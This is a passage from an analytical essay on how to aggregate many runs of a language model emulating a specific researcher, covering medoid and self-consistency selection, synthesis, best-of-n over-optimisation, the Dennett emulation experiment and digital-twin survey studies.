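The medoid doesn't always match the majority vote, however. If the seven standard memos cite different evidence, their similarity to each other might be only 0.5. Their average similarity to all the other memos then falls to 0.47, and the method picks a planted-mistakes memo, which averages 0.49, although seven of the ten runs disagree with it. That would be a lucky result here, but the same calculation would favour three runs that had all fallen back on the same stock phrases.

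A memo whose content falls between the two groups can also be chosen. Suppose one of the seven standard memos concludes "yes" but mentions the planted mistakes as a caveat, and has a similarity of 0.75 to the other standard memos and 0.65 to the unusual ones. Its average similarity is 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the other six standard memos and 0.52 for the unusual ones. The laboratory would then get a favourable verdict with a caveat, which only one run in ten wrote and the original researcher would reject.

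Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025) studied this problem in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. In one of their examples, a customer's router keeps dropping its connection, and a support model must reply with either repair steps or a draft warranty email. The standard method chose a reply that mixed the two, which the instructions ruled out. Across 3,000 sets of outputs built to differ in emotion, in format or in purpose (a question or an offer, for example), the chosen output was also the best representative of its own group in 36% of cases with one common similarity measure and 48% with another.

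Three adjustments that take account of these groups did much better. They also raised win rates on two general tests of instruction-following by up to 13.7 percentage points. For the router, the adjusted method chose an email, because emails were the largest group among the candidate replies. In the oversight example, it would probably return a clean standard memo instead of the muddled one. That would avoid the compromise but leave out the original's doubt entirely. The study also varied the form of the replies rather than their arguments. Similarity measures may be worse at distinguishing arguments, because ten memos about one oversight method share most of their vocabulary even when their conclusions differ.

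### Asking a model which memo is most consistent

Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, replaced the similarity measure with a request to a language model.

1. Sample several answers. They usually sampled eight.
2. Put all the answers into one prompt.
3. Ask the model to select the most consistent answer.
4. Return that answer unchanged.

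The method nearly matched ordinary voting on tasks where voting was possible. On the GSM8K word problems, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% with the method, 90.4% with a vote and 82.9% with an answer picked at random. The method also beat random selection on open-ended questions that test for common misconceptions, where voting was impossible. A judge model rated 67.7% of the selected answers truthful, compared with 62.9% of random ones. Changing the order of the answers hardly affected the scores.

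The method was less accurate on GSM8K with 16 answers than with eight, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the model reading long prompts poorly and counting imperfectly. Current models read long prompts much better, but ten research memos are also much longer than 16 solutions to a word problem. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) reports that the method loses accuracy on short answers. The paper's alternative, which uses learned embeddings to measure consistency, did better on average across six short-answer and five long-answer benchmarks.

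Given the ten memos, a model that follows the instruction should pick one of the seven standard ones. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the question called for a list of names and no two answers gave the same list, so the model chose the list whose names appeared most often in the others. With memos, the same approach would probably favour the one whose points appear most often in the others.

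The wording of the request also affects which answer the model chooses. When Chen and colleagues asked for the most detailed summary of a government report instead of the most consistent one, a score for overlap with an expert's summary rose from 40.2 to 42.4. A memo that defends an unusual view may need more explanation, so asking for detail might favour the three. But it would equally favour a long memo from a run that had gone wrong. A laboratory could also ask which memo is most consistent with the original's essays. The model would then score each memo for fidelity instead of looking for agreement among the runs.

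### Writing a synthesis

Instead of choosing a memo, a laboratory can ask for a new one.

1. Put the question and all ten memos into a fresh context.
2. Ask a model to compare them and write the best single memo it can, using whatever is useful in each.
3. Return the new memo.

*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) stresses that a model that merges answers can combine passages, reorganise arguments and add its own explanations, so the result may differ from every input. For a numerical forecast, the merged answer might simply be the average. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) finds that answers constructed from several samples can outperform the best choice among those samples, at least when the answers have a structure that a program can compute on.

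The evidence on research tasks favours synthesis. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared a system that writes a new answer from several agents' work with a variant that adopts one agent's answer. Synthesis did much better on open-ended research, apparently because each agent had found only some of the good material. The difference was smaller on search tasks, where an agent's answer is usually clearly right or wrong. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), the synthesised answer differed from the majority vote on 5–7% of questions, and on about 1% it was correct even though every attempt was wrong.

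*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) disputes how much synthesis adds. It cites an earlier finding that synthesised answers are often copies of one of the inputs, and argues that a model trained to choose can do as well as synthesis. The disagreement may be due to the task, since there is little to combine when one attempt at a mathematics problem is already correct.

All these studies measured quality or correctness, and none appears to have tested whether a merged text keeps an argument that only a minority of the inputs made, which matters most in the oversight example. The merged memo might drop the doubt or reduce it to a caveat. It could also side with the three runs that raised it, because a model that reads all ten arguments can adopt a good one even if few runs made it. Choosing the medoid or asking for the most consistent memo doesn't allow for that.

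If each run raises the doubt 30% of the time, at least one of ten memos contains it 97% of the time. The merged memo then reaches the original's answer more often than a single run does if the writing model adopts the doubt at least 31% of the time when it sees it. But a mistake that one run in ten makes, such as misremembering a paper, also appears in at least one of the memos 65% of the time. The doubt and the mistake can both look like odd claims found in only a few memos, and the model has to tell which one the original would make.

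The result therefore depends on who writes the synthesis and with what instructions. A model in its default persona would presumably decide whether to keep the doubt by judging whether it is true. Another run of the emulated researcher could judge whether the doubt sounds like the original, and it might recognise an argument it would not have produced itself. This seems the most promising option for fidelity, though it is untested. *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) merges answers by looking for agreement among their segments, which would tend to remove anything that only three memos contain. A laboratory could instead have the model list every distinct argument, with the number of runs that made it, before writing any verdict.

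### What a score contains

Selection, or *best-of-n*, keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ memos, so the runs do not need to agree. If the scorer, a person or a model, can recognise the original researcher's doubt, it is enough for one memo in ten to express it.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that extra samples help only if the candidates differ and the selector is reliable. Selectors can be quite good for mathematics. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini write eight proofs for each of 134 problems and then pick one. Comparing the proofs in pairs, as in a tournament, improved accuracy by 17% and worked better than rating each proof alone. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024) similarly found that a judge model picked better answers when it compared each candidate with the others than when it rated each by itself.

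A proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it. A scorer who has to judge fidelity will be partly measuring something else, such as polish, caution or agreement with the scorer's own opinions. Let $F$ be a memo's fidelity and $T$ its appeal to the scorer's taste, both independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is

$$S = rF + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,T$$

where $r$ is the correlation between score and fidelity. The highest of 16 such scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. But the memo that gets this score has an expected fidelity of only $1.77r$, while its expected appeal to the scorer's taste is $1.77\sqrt{1-r^2}$.

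| Correlation of score with fidelity | Fidelity gain, best of 4 | Fidelity gain, best of 16 | Fidelity gain, best of 64 | Shift towards scorer's taste, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 1.41 | 1.87 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.17 | 1.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 1.68 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.77 |
| −0.2 | −0.21 | −0.35 | −0.47 | 1.73 |

If scores have a correlation of 0.3 with fidelity to the original researcher, selection raises the score three times as much as it raises fidelity, measured in standard deviations. Going from 16 runs to 64 takes four times as much compute and increases the fidelity gain by only a third, so a better scorer usually helps more than extra runs.

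The correlation between a memo's score and its fidelity to the original researcher is quite possibly negative on the questions that matter most. If the researcher dismisses a track record that the scorer thinks settles the matter, the scorer will mark down the more faithful memos because they dismiss it more firmly.

### When choosing harder makes the answer worse

In the normal model, more runs never reduce expected fidelity as long as $r$ is positive. But real scorers can be reliable about most memos and wrong about the ones they score highest, and then adding runs eventually lowers expected fidelity.

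Suppose 60% of runs write a weak standard memo, 30% write one with the original's doubt, and 10% write an exceptionally polished standard memo. The scorer ranks the polished memos first, the ones with the doubt second, and the weak ones last. The chance that the selected memo contains the doubt is $0.9^n - 0.6^n$:

| Runs | Selected memo has the original's doubt | Selected memo is polished and standard |
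|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 45% | 19% |
| 4 | 53% | 34% |
| 8 | 41% | 57% |
| 16 | 19% | 81% |
| 32 | 3% | 97% |

Four runs are much better than one, but 16 are worse. The laboratory might not suspect this, because the correlation between a memo's rank and whether it has the doubt is a respectable 0.57, and the scorer and the original would disagree about which memo is better in only 6% of random pairs. With enough runs, however, the selected memo almost always comes from the small group that the scorer misjudges.

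Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's worth. They use *reward hacking* to mean the point at which scores keep rising while true quality falls. They prove that, as $n$ grows, the expected true quality of the best-of-n answer either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. It may therefore improve and then decline, as in the table, or decline from the start.

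To test this, they scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts with small, imperfect scorers, and used a larger scoring model's ratings as the true quality. With some of the scorers, true quality rose and then fell as $n$ increased. In a more artificial test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, they made the scorer wrong about only the top 5%. Above about 50 samples, choosing less aggressively gave a true quality roughly 10% higher than always taking the top-scoring answer. The first experiment measured true quality only by another model's ratings. Both experiments used small, dated models, but the mechanism does not depend on model size.

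Khalaf and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is to choose the best $n$ using a sample of outputs that have both the scorer's ratings and true ratings, which would give four in the example above. The second, *soft best-of-n*, picks an output at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda S}$. When $\lambda$ is zero, every output is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Setting $\lambda$ well also requires true ratings, so the original researcher has to read and rate a set of memos.

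Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They judge an output by its *win rate*, the probability that a perfect judge would prefer it to a fresh sample from the same model, with ties counting half. If the scorer and the perfect judge usually agree about pairs of typical outputs, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is as good as any method can be. Win rate suits this purpose because the original researcher can more easily say which of two memos is closer to their own view than score either one.

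Even then, a very large $n$ leads to reward hacking. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that penalises outputs the model would rarely produce, and prove that its performance does not decline as $n$ grows. The drawback for an emulated researcher is that the penalty applies to a view that only one run in a hundred reaches, which may be a fluke that happens to score well but may also be the original researcher's view.

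### The Dennett experiment

The scorers so far have mostly been models that rate quality. An experiment with the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows how well people who know a person's work can judge only whether an answer resembles that person's own. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on Dennett's writings, with his permission. They asked Dennett ten questions on subjects such as God, consciousness and free will, and he answered each in a paragraph. They then asked the model the same questions in a prompt formatted as an interview and collected four answers to each.

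According to Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *Results* (2022), the team filtered the machine answers by mechanical rules, without selecting for quality. They cut each answer to about the length of Dennett's and rejected any that was too short or contained the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett", which excluded about a third of the outputs. They kept the first four that passed and made the punctuation uniform so that it would not reveal which answers were the machine's.

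The 425 participants tried to pick Dennett's answer out of the five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Participants | Number | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 5.1 of 10 |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog | 302 | 4.8 of 10 |
| Online participants with college degrees | 98 | 1.2 of 5 |

The team had expected the experts to get at least eight right. Only one got nine, and nobody got all ten. The experts and blog readers also rated every answer from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5 ("exactly like"). The experts' ratings averaged 3.5 for Dennett's own answers and 2.3 for the machine's.

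On two questions, the experts picked one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. The harder one asked whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs. Dennett had replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they cannot act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five of the 25 experts chose this. Eleven chose a machine answer which claimed that some robots already have beliefs and cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, to whom Dennett often referred. Eight chose another, which called a computer's internal representations a kind of fiction. (Schwitzgebel later found that he had let this last answer run longer than the rules allowed, one of three such slips among the forty. He did not think they affected the overall result.)

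The other question was about free will. Dennett wrote that anyone who can ask for reasons and weigh them already has it. Eleven experts preferred a machine answer that distinguished several kinds of freedom, a standard point among philosophers who, like Dennett, think free will can exist in a world governed by physical causes. Schwitzgebel found the machine's answers blander than Dennett's and lacking his cleverness.

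Dennett told Vice that most of the machine's answers were "pretty good" (*In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*). A few were nonsense or clearly got his views wrong, but a few of the best were "something I would sign on to without further ado".

### What experts look for

GPT-3 is very weak by today's standards, and a current model would probably be harder to tell from Dennett in a single paragraph. The experiment also did not test extended conversation, and Schwitzgebel was sure that the experts would soon have noticed the difference if they could have questioned the model.

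On the robot question, 20 of the 25 experts did not pick Dennett's own answer, even though the conditions for selection were favourable. The experts knew Dennett's work, they were judging likeness to him rather than truth, and his real answer was always among the five. A laboratory choosing among ten memos has no real answer in the set.

The machine answers that beat Dennett's resembled his published work. Experts know a person mainly through that work, so they are likely to favour an answer that repeats its themes over one in which the person says something unexpected. A colleague of the original in the oversight example might do the same. A memo that uses the track record as evidence and cites the original's best-known results could easily seem more typical than one that applies an old doubt about planted mistakes to a new subject.

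The experts' judgements were still useful. They rated Dennett's answers well above the machine's, and on eight of the ten questions no machine answer was more popular than his. Pooling several experts' judgements would therefore have worked much better than relying on one expert. But pooling corrects only the mistakes that differ from expert to expert, and on the other two questions too many experts preferred the same wrong answer.

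The answer that eleven experts chose may also have been closer to Dennett's long-held view than the paragraph he wrote that day. He later told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence to his robot answer, because he does regard chess computers as very limited agents to which people can usefully attribute beliefs. He also would have signed some of the machine's answers, so a person can find an answer acceptable even if they would never have given it.

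A laboratory therefore has to decide whether it wants to know what the original researcher would say or what they would accept. The researcher can settle both with little reading if someone first groups the memos by argument and selects each group's medoid, the memo most similar to the rest of the group. In the oversight example, this leaves two memos to read instead of ten and keeps the doubt even if few runs raised it. The researcher should give their own answer before seeing either memo, as Dennett did, because a well-written memo might change their mind.

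## Whether the runs contain the person's distinctive views

Every aggregation rule depends on what the runs produce. If none of the ten memos contains the original researcher's doubt about planted mistakes, only a merge could include it, and only if the model writing the merged memo came up with it independently.

Most of the evidence on how much of a person a model expresses comes from studies in which digital twins answer surveys. Each study covers hundreds or thousands of people, which helps because a person's idiosyncrasies show up only in comparison with other people.

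### The same persona asked three times

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Konrad Suchecki and Laurent Florès built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts the respondent had given: their country, nine circumstances such as age, education and health, and how much they cared about 21 values such as following rules or protecting nature. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answered 15 questions about trust, immigration, climate change and similar subjects as each persona. Suchecki and Florès compared these answers with the real respondent's.

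For 1,000 of the personas, GPT-5-mini answered every question three times, in separate calls with no shared history. A laboratory would use the same procedure and then combine the answers. Two runs of the same persona gave exactly the same answer 70.5% of the time. On average, 82.5% of the variance in the model's answers to a question came from differences between personas that recurred in every run, and the other 17.5% was variation between runs of the same persona.

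The runs agreed with each other much better than they agreed with the people. The correlation between GPT-5-mini's answers and the real respondents' answers was 0.259, where 1 would be a perfect match in ordering and 0 no relation at all. A simple regression that used the same 31 facts reached 0.436. (The regression had learned from thousands of real answers to each question, which the model had not, so this was not an equal contest. It does show that the facts contained more information than the model's answers reflected.)

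People who share all 31 facts still give different answers. The facts left 80.8% of the variance in people's answers to a question unexplained. GPT-5-mini's run-to-run variance was 9.8% of the total, or about 12% of the unexplained part. Runs also depart from the profile by chance, whereas a person may do so for lasting reasons. Suchecki and Florès conclude that averaging repeated runs would give a steadier estimate of the model's answer for that profile but would not recover the individual.

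### How far averaging could raise the match

Their published figures allow a rough calculation of the most that averaging could achieve. (The calculation is not theirs.) Treat each answer by the model as a stable part plus run noise. The random word choices that make one run differ from another cannot depend on what the real respondent said, so the noise is unrelated to the respondent's answer. Averaging $n$ runs therefore leaves the covariance with people's answers unchanged. It reduces the variance of the model's answers from 1 to $\text{ICC}+(1-\text{ICC})/n$, where ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the stable share. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation gives

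$$r(n) = r(1)\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\text{ICC}}}$$

The expression under the root is the effective number of votes from the earlier section on voting, with ICC in place of $\rho$. With a stable share of 0.825, an unlimited number of runs is equivalent to only 1.2 independent runs.

| Runs averaged | Correlation with the real respondents |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.259 |
| 3 | 0.276 |
| 10 | 0.282 |
| Unlimited | 0.285 |
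| Regression on the same facts | 0.436 |

Unlimited runs would close about 15% of the gap between a single run and the regression. The limit is approximate because 0.259 and 0.825 are averages over 15 questions, and the stable share varies between questions. Even with the lowest share for any question, 0.645, the limit would be only 0.32.

The question with that lowest share was about interest in politics. Among the real respondents, 20.1% said that they were not at all interested, but the models gave that answer only about 0.1% of the time. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 88.6% of its personas. A laboratory could therefore run the persona of someone with no interest in politics hundreds of times without once getting the answer "not at all interested".

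### Richer profiles

Thirty-one facts are a thin description, and a fuller profile might capture more of the person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, using digital twins that had each person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text. The same people and their twins then answered the questions in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

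Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between the twin's answers and the person's, as a share of the answer scale. Full profiles were hardly more accurate than demographics alone. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, which is 0.014 lower than with full profiles, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation across people rose more clearly, from 0.080 with no personal information to 0.145 with demographics and 0.197 with the full profile.

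The twins' answers were also closer to those of the model without a persona (an average distance of 17.5% of the scale) than to those of the people they represented (25.2%). The twins had not been through a long working session, so this bias towards the default persona was there from the start and was not caused by persona drift.

Peng and colleagues got their best correlation, 0.232, by setting the temperature to zero, compared with 0.197 at the usual 0.7. Like averaging many runs, this removes most of the run noise, though the two methods are not the same. The gain is small, like the calculated one.

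Accuracy and correlation can differ because accuracy measures how close each twin's answer is to the person's, while correlation measures how well the twins' answers track differences between people. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that know only the demographics might say 3 for both, while twins with full profiles might say 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, so accuracy is the same, but only the twins with full profiles rank the two people correctly. A laboratory that wants the original's distinctive views needs twins that capture such differences, and accuracy can be high even when they don't.

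### Which part of an answer is personal

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out what twins of this kind miss. They split each answer into four parts:

- The *item mean* is the average answer that people give to the question.
- The *person signal* is how far this person's answers lie above or below average across all questions.
- The *person-by-item signal* is how far the person reliably departs from the average on this particular question, beyond that general tendency.
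- *Noise* is whatever changes when the person answers the same question again.

In the oversight example, other experts say 80% on average and the original says 30%. Suppose the original's forecasts usually run 5 points below those of other experts, and that the original would average 33% if asked this question many times. The original's answer is then 80 − 5 − 42 − 3 = 30, where −5 is the person signal, −42 is the person-by-item signal and −3 is noise. An emulation that had picked up only the original's general pessimism would give 75%. It would miss the 42-point person-by-item signal, which includes the effect of the original's distrust of planted mistakes.

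Ahn and colleagues separated lasting differences between people from noise using Twin-2K-500, the dataset behind the twins in the 19 studies. In this dataset, about 2,000 Americans answered some questions twice, a median of about four weeks apart. Over 49 questions, 61.2% of the variance in people's departures from the item mean was stable. This share is the *retest ceiling*, the best score any emulation could reach, because people answer differently when asked again. Person-by-item signal made up 54.8 of the 61.2 percentage points.

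Given profiles that left out the answers to those 49 questions, GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.28% of the variance in people's departures, or about 9% of the ceiling. It recovered about a third of the person signal but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, falling short of 100% because those answers contain noise too. Most of what the model missed was therefore something lasting about the person rather than inconsistency in their answers.

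Averaging would not have helped much here either, because the best twins that Ahn and colleagues scored in the 19 studies already ran at temperature zero. Those twins explained 4.44% of the variance in people's departures.

### Why the personal part goes missing

The evidence suggests that the profiles lack some of the relevant information and that the models fail to use some of what is there. A regression that Ahn and colleagues fitted to the same records explained 15.35% of the variance in departures in Twin-2K-500, about three times as much as the model did. As in the European study, the regression had the advantage of being trained on other people's answers to each question.

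How much person-by-item signal the model recovered depended heavily on the question's topic. The recovered signal accounted for 13.4 percentage points of the variance on ten questions about which policies people supported, but only 0.4 points on the 29 questions outside that set, although people's answers contained about as much stable person-by-item signal there. A profile seems to help with questions that resemble something in it and hardly at all with others.

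Suchecki and Florès similarly found that models tended to rely most on the persona fact closest in meaning to the question. When GPT-5-mini answered whether the government should reduce income differences, the persona's rating of equal treatment accounted for 67% of the variation in its answers that the persona explained. Among real respondents, that rating accounted for 14%, and country mattered most.

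That habit would be a serious problem in the oversight example. A model that favours the nearest statement would skip the old papers on planted mistakes and build on whatever the original researcher once wrote about testing AI systems, even a passing remark, and all ten runs could do this.

The runs' answers might also show no sign that relevant information is missing. In another experiment, Suchecki and Florès withheld the three most influential facts for each question. About 53% of answers changed, compared with 29.5% between identical calls. But the answers became more uniform across personas, with the share of the most common option rising from 45% to 55%, and nothing in the replies indicated that information was missing. The experiment measured agreement among different personas rather than among runs of one, but it suggests that a laboratory should not expect runs to disagree more when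 the relevant essay is absent.

Looking up the person's most relevant earlier answers for each question improves accuracy slightly. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas of 500 members of a Dutch survey panel from answers they gave before 2023, and tested them on later answers by the same people. On the panel's regular questionnaires, GPT-5.4 picked the person's exact answer 47.8% of the time with no personal information. This rose to 50.7% with background facts, 52.1% when a summary of the person's earlier answers was added, and 53.1% when the software also looked up the earlier answers closest in meaning to the question.

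Jia and colleagues also found that the personas did best for people with common patterns of answers and worst for people with rare ones. Peng and colleagues found that their twins were more accurate for people with moderate political views. This is a problem for a laboratory that chooses to emulate someone because their views are unusual.

Fine-tuning has so far not fixed the problem. Ahn and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models with their untuned versions and found that the fine-tuned twins differed more from one another, but less in the ways that the people did. In the 19 studies, fine-tuning widened the spread of the twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the person-by-item signal that the twins recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variance. In Twin-2K-500, that signal fell from 5.67 to 0.52 percentage points.

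One reason may be that the training teaches a model more about particular questions than about how people differ. In a third comparison, a model trained on 170 social science experiments explained 7.57% of the variance in people's departures on those experiments but only 0.73% on 40 others, where a model with no such training explained 1.77%. All the fine-tuned models here were trained on answers from many people, so training on one researcher's collected papers could still work better.

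### Two checks for a combined answer

Ahn and colleagues propose an *item-mean baseline*, which predicts that the person will give the average of everyone else's answers to each question. It uses no information about the person, yet it was more accurate than the model in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In Twin-2K-500, the baseline reached 92.6% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers, and the model reached 89.0%. A model can therefore score near 90% of human consistency by learning only what people in general say.

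For an emulated researcher, the equivalent baseline is the average answer of comparable colleagues. An invented set of five forecasts shows how the comparison works:

| Forecast (%) | Colleagues' average | Original | Combined answer of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight method | 80 | 30 | 78 |
| Second question | 20 | 25 | 22 |
| Third question | 60 | 55 | 65 |
| Fourth question | 90 | 90 | 88 |
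| Fifth question | 40 | 50 | 42 |
| Average distance from the original | 14.0 | 0 | 14.2 |

The combined answer differs from the original researcher's by about 14 points on average, which a laboratory might report as 86% accuracy. The average of the colleagues' answers is just as close, without using any of the researcher's papers. On the one question where the researcher disagrees strongly with everyone else, the researcher's answer is 50 points from the colleagues' average, while the emulation's is 2 points from it.

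The second check is a *shuffled-person test*. Ahn and colleagues scored the twins' predictions in the 19 studies against the wrong people, using 10,000 random reassignments. The share of variance explained fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%, so the twins did contain a little information about the specific people they modeled.

A laboratory could run the same test by emulating several researchers in the same way:

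1. Collect each real researcher's answers to a common set of new questions.
2. Run each emulation many times and combine its answers with the chosen rule.
3. Subtract the average human answer to each question from both the real and the combined answers.
4. Measure how well each emulation's departures match those of its own original.
5. Repeat the measurement with the emulations assigned to the wrong originals.

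If the emulations match other researchers as well as they match their own originals, they have captured something general, such as the caution of experienced researchers. The laboratory should apply both checks to the combined answers as well as to single runs, because voting can remove distinctive views that some runs contain.

The questions also have to be new. Peng and colleagues tested whether twins show the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The twins showed it strongly in a classic experiment but not at all in a new one, presumably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic one. An emulation could likewise do well on questions that the original researcher has already answered in print.

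### Simulated philosophers

Surveys of the general public might be a poor guide to experts. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, used seven models to simulate how 277 professional philosophers would answer 100 questions from a survey of their field. The simulated answers could be compared with the positions the philosophers had published.

Real philosophers disagreed with one another more than their simulated versions did. The variance of the simulated answers to a question was lower by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4, depending on the model. On 10 of the 100 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher whose reply the researchers could score. The size of the difference is uncertain because the real philosophers answered only 19% of the questions, mostly those on subjects they knew.

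The models also exaggerated how far a speciality determines a philosopher's views. In the full survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour Aristotle's account of practical reason, but among the simulated philosophers the gap averaged 69 points. Four of the models also had philosophers of biology favour a biological account of personal identity by an average of 43 points, although the full survey reported no such significant tendency. Some stereotypes were correct, such as that philosophers of religion are far more likely to be theists.

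The study does not test the kind of emulated researcher a laboratory would build. The models received only a profile listing each philosopher's specialities, interests, doctorate and year of graduation, and none of the philosopher's writings. They also ran at temperature zero, so there were no varied runs to combine. Shi and Haupt leave open whether sampling with more randomness would restore some of the diversity. The European results suggest that it would add variation, but that little of it would reflect the views of the person being emulated.

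The study does show how a model answers by default when it has little information about a person beyond their field. An emulation with a researcher's full papers may also give default answers to any question that it fails to connect to those papers.

### More favourable results

In the best-known positive result, Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. Peng and colleagues write that the resulting agents answered questions from a long-running US social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers. Suchecki and Florès add that these agents did better than agents given only demographic information.

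Interviews may be better material than lists of answers, because people explain themselves in them. A researcher's papers have the same advantage. But the 85% figure compares whole answers rather than departures from the average, so typical answers could score well. Park and colleagues also reported a much higher correlation than the 0.197 in the 19 studies, but they computed it across questions for each person. A twin can do well on that measure by predicting which questions most people answer "yes". Peng and colleagues instead computed the correlation across people for each question. They also point out that the data from Park and colleagues are not public, which makes it hard to tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

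Twins sometimes capture individual differences well. On one outcome in the 19 studies, people's feeling of lacking control, the correlation was 0.105 for twins built from demographics and 0.555 for twins built from the full profile. The profiles included 19 personality tests, so they probably contained something close to the question. Results on the policy questions in Twin-2K-500 support the same conclusion. Most runs of an emulation would therefore probably express the views that the original often states on familiar subjects.

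*MirrorMind*, the system for simulating individual scientists, is closer to what a laboratory needs because it works from a scientist's own papers. It searches them by meaning and by exact wording, so it is less likely to miss a rare technical term. Its tests measure knowledge of the scientist's work more than judgement. For example, if the other nine candidates were on different subjects, a system could often pick out the scientist's next paper from its topic alone.

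Searching only one period of the scientist's career could make unusual connections less likely. It keeps out irrelevant passages, but it might also keep out an essay from another period on a different subject, such as the one that explained the distrust of planted mistakes. The map of the scientist's favoured concepts might still include the idea if the software had marked it as important.

### From surveys to research

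A researcher's judgements could be easier to emulate than survey answers. Ahn and colleagues illustrate the person-by-item signal with someone who likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. Nothing else about a person implies such tastes, so a model without the answer can only guess. But a researcher's opinion on a new method often follows from principles they have defended in print, so a capable model could work it out. Considered forecasts may also be steadier than survey answers ticked in seconds, which would raise the retest ceiling. Nobody seems to have measured this for research questions.

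Other differences from surveys make emulating a researcher harder. Survey questions have usually circulated for years, and models are trained on a lot of text about how people answer them. A new research problem has no such record. The researcher also hasn't answered it before, so the emulation lacks the person's own earlier answer, which was by far the best predictor in Twin-2K-500. Research also takes longer than answering a survey question, so drift has more time to add to the initial mismatch between the emulation and the person.

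A model's knowledge can also make it differ from the person it emulates. Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly when the people they represented did not. An emulated researcher will have read papers that the original has not, and may drop a doubt because it knows of a reply to it. The original might find that reply persuasive or weak, and we cannot tell which from the runs.

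### Tests on a named researcher

No published study appears to have directly tested combined runs on a named researcher, although a laboratory may have done so privately and a small study could easily have gone unnoticed. The Dennett experiment compared his new answers with separate outputs from the model, and Gu and colleagues used published papers as the standard.

The number of questions such a test needs depends on how much the emulation improves on the colleagues' average. Suppose its combined answer is closer to the original's than the colleagues' average is on 65% of questions. Experimenters would need around 90 questions to have about an 80% chance of telling this apart from a coin toss at the usual 5% significance level. At ten minutes each, those questions would take 15 hours of the original's time, not counting any repeats to measure the retest ceiling. Experimenters should also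 include many questions on which the original is likely to disagree with colleagues, because on the others even a perfect emulation could hardly beat the colleagues' average.

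## What voting would do to perfectly faithful copies

Even an emulation with no starting misfit and no drift would not always give the same answer, because people answer differently on different days. Each run would be a fair sample of what the original might say on a given day. Voting and averaging would have no shared error to amplify or preserve, but they would still change the answer.

### Losing the original's uncertainty

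Suppose the laboratory asks whether to publish its oversight method, and the original researcher would say yes on 60% of days. A single run would also say yes 60% of the time, but a majority vote of 101 runs would almost always be yes. The laboratory would get the same answer from copies of someone who had never doubted that it should publish.

The distortion grows with the number of questions. If the laboratory asks ten unrelated questions of this kind, the original would say yes to six of them on average, and to all ten on only about one day in 165. A vote among many copies would almost always produce ten yeses, because yes is the original's most common answer to each question.

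Reporting the distribution avoids this and requires nothing extra. If about 60 of 100 runs say yes, the laboratory can see that the original is undecided. The standard error of that share is about five percentage points.

A fidelity test that counts matching answers would still score the vote above a single perfect copy. If the original says yes with probability 0.6, a single perfect copy gives the same answer with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, while a very large vote almost always says yes and so matches 60% of the time. Counting matches therefore rewards the laboratory for hiding the original's doubt. Scoring stated probabilities by squared error avoids this, because reporting "60% yes" has an expected error of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for a flat "yes".

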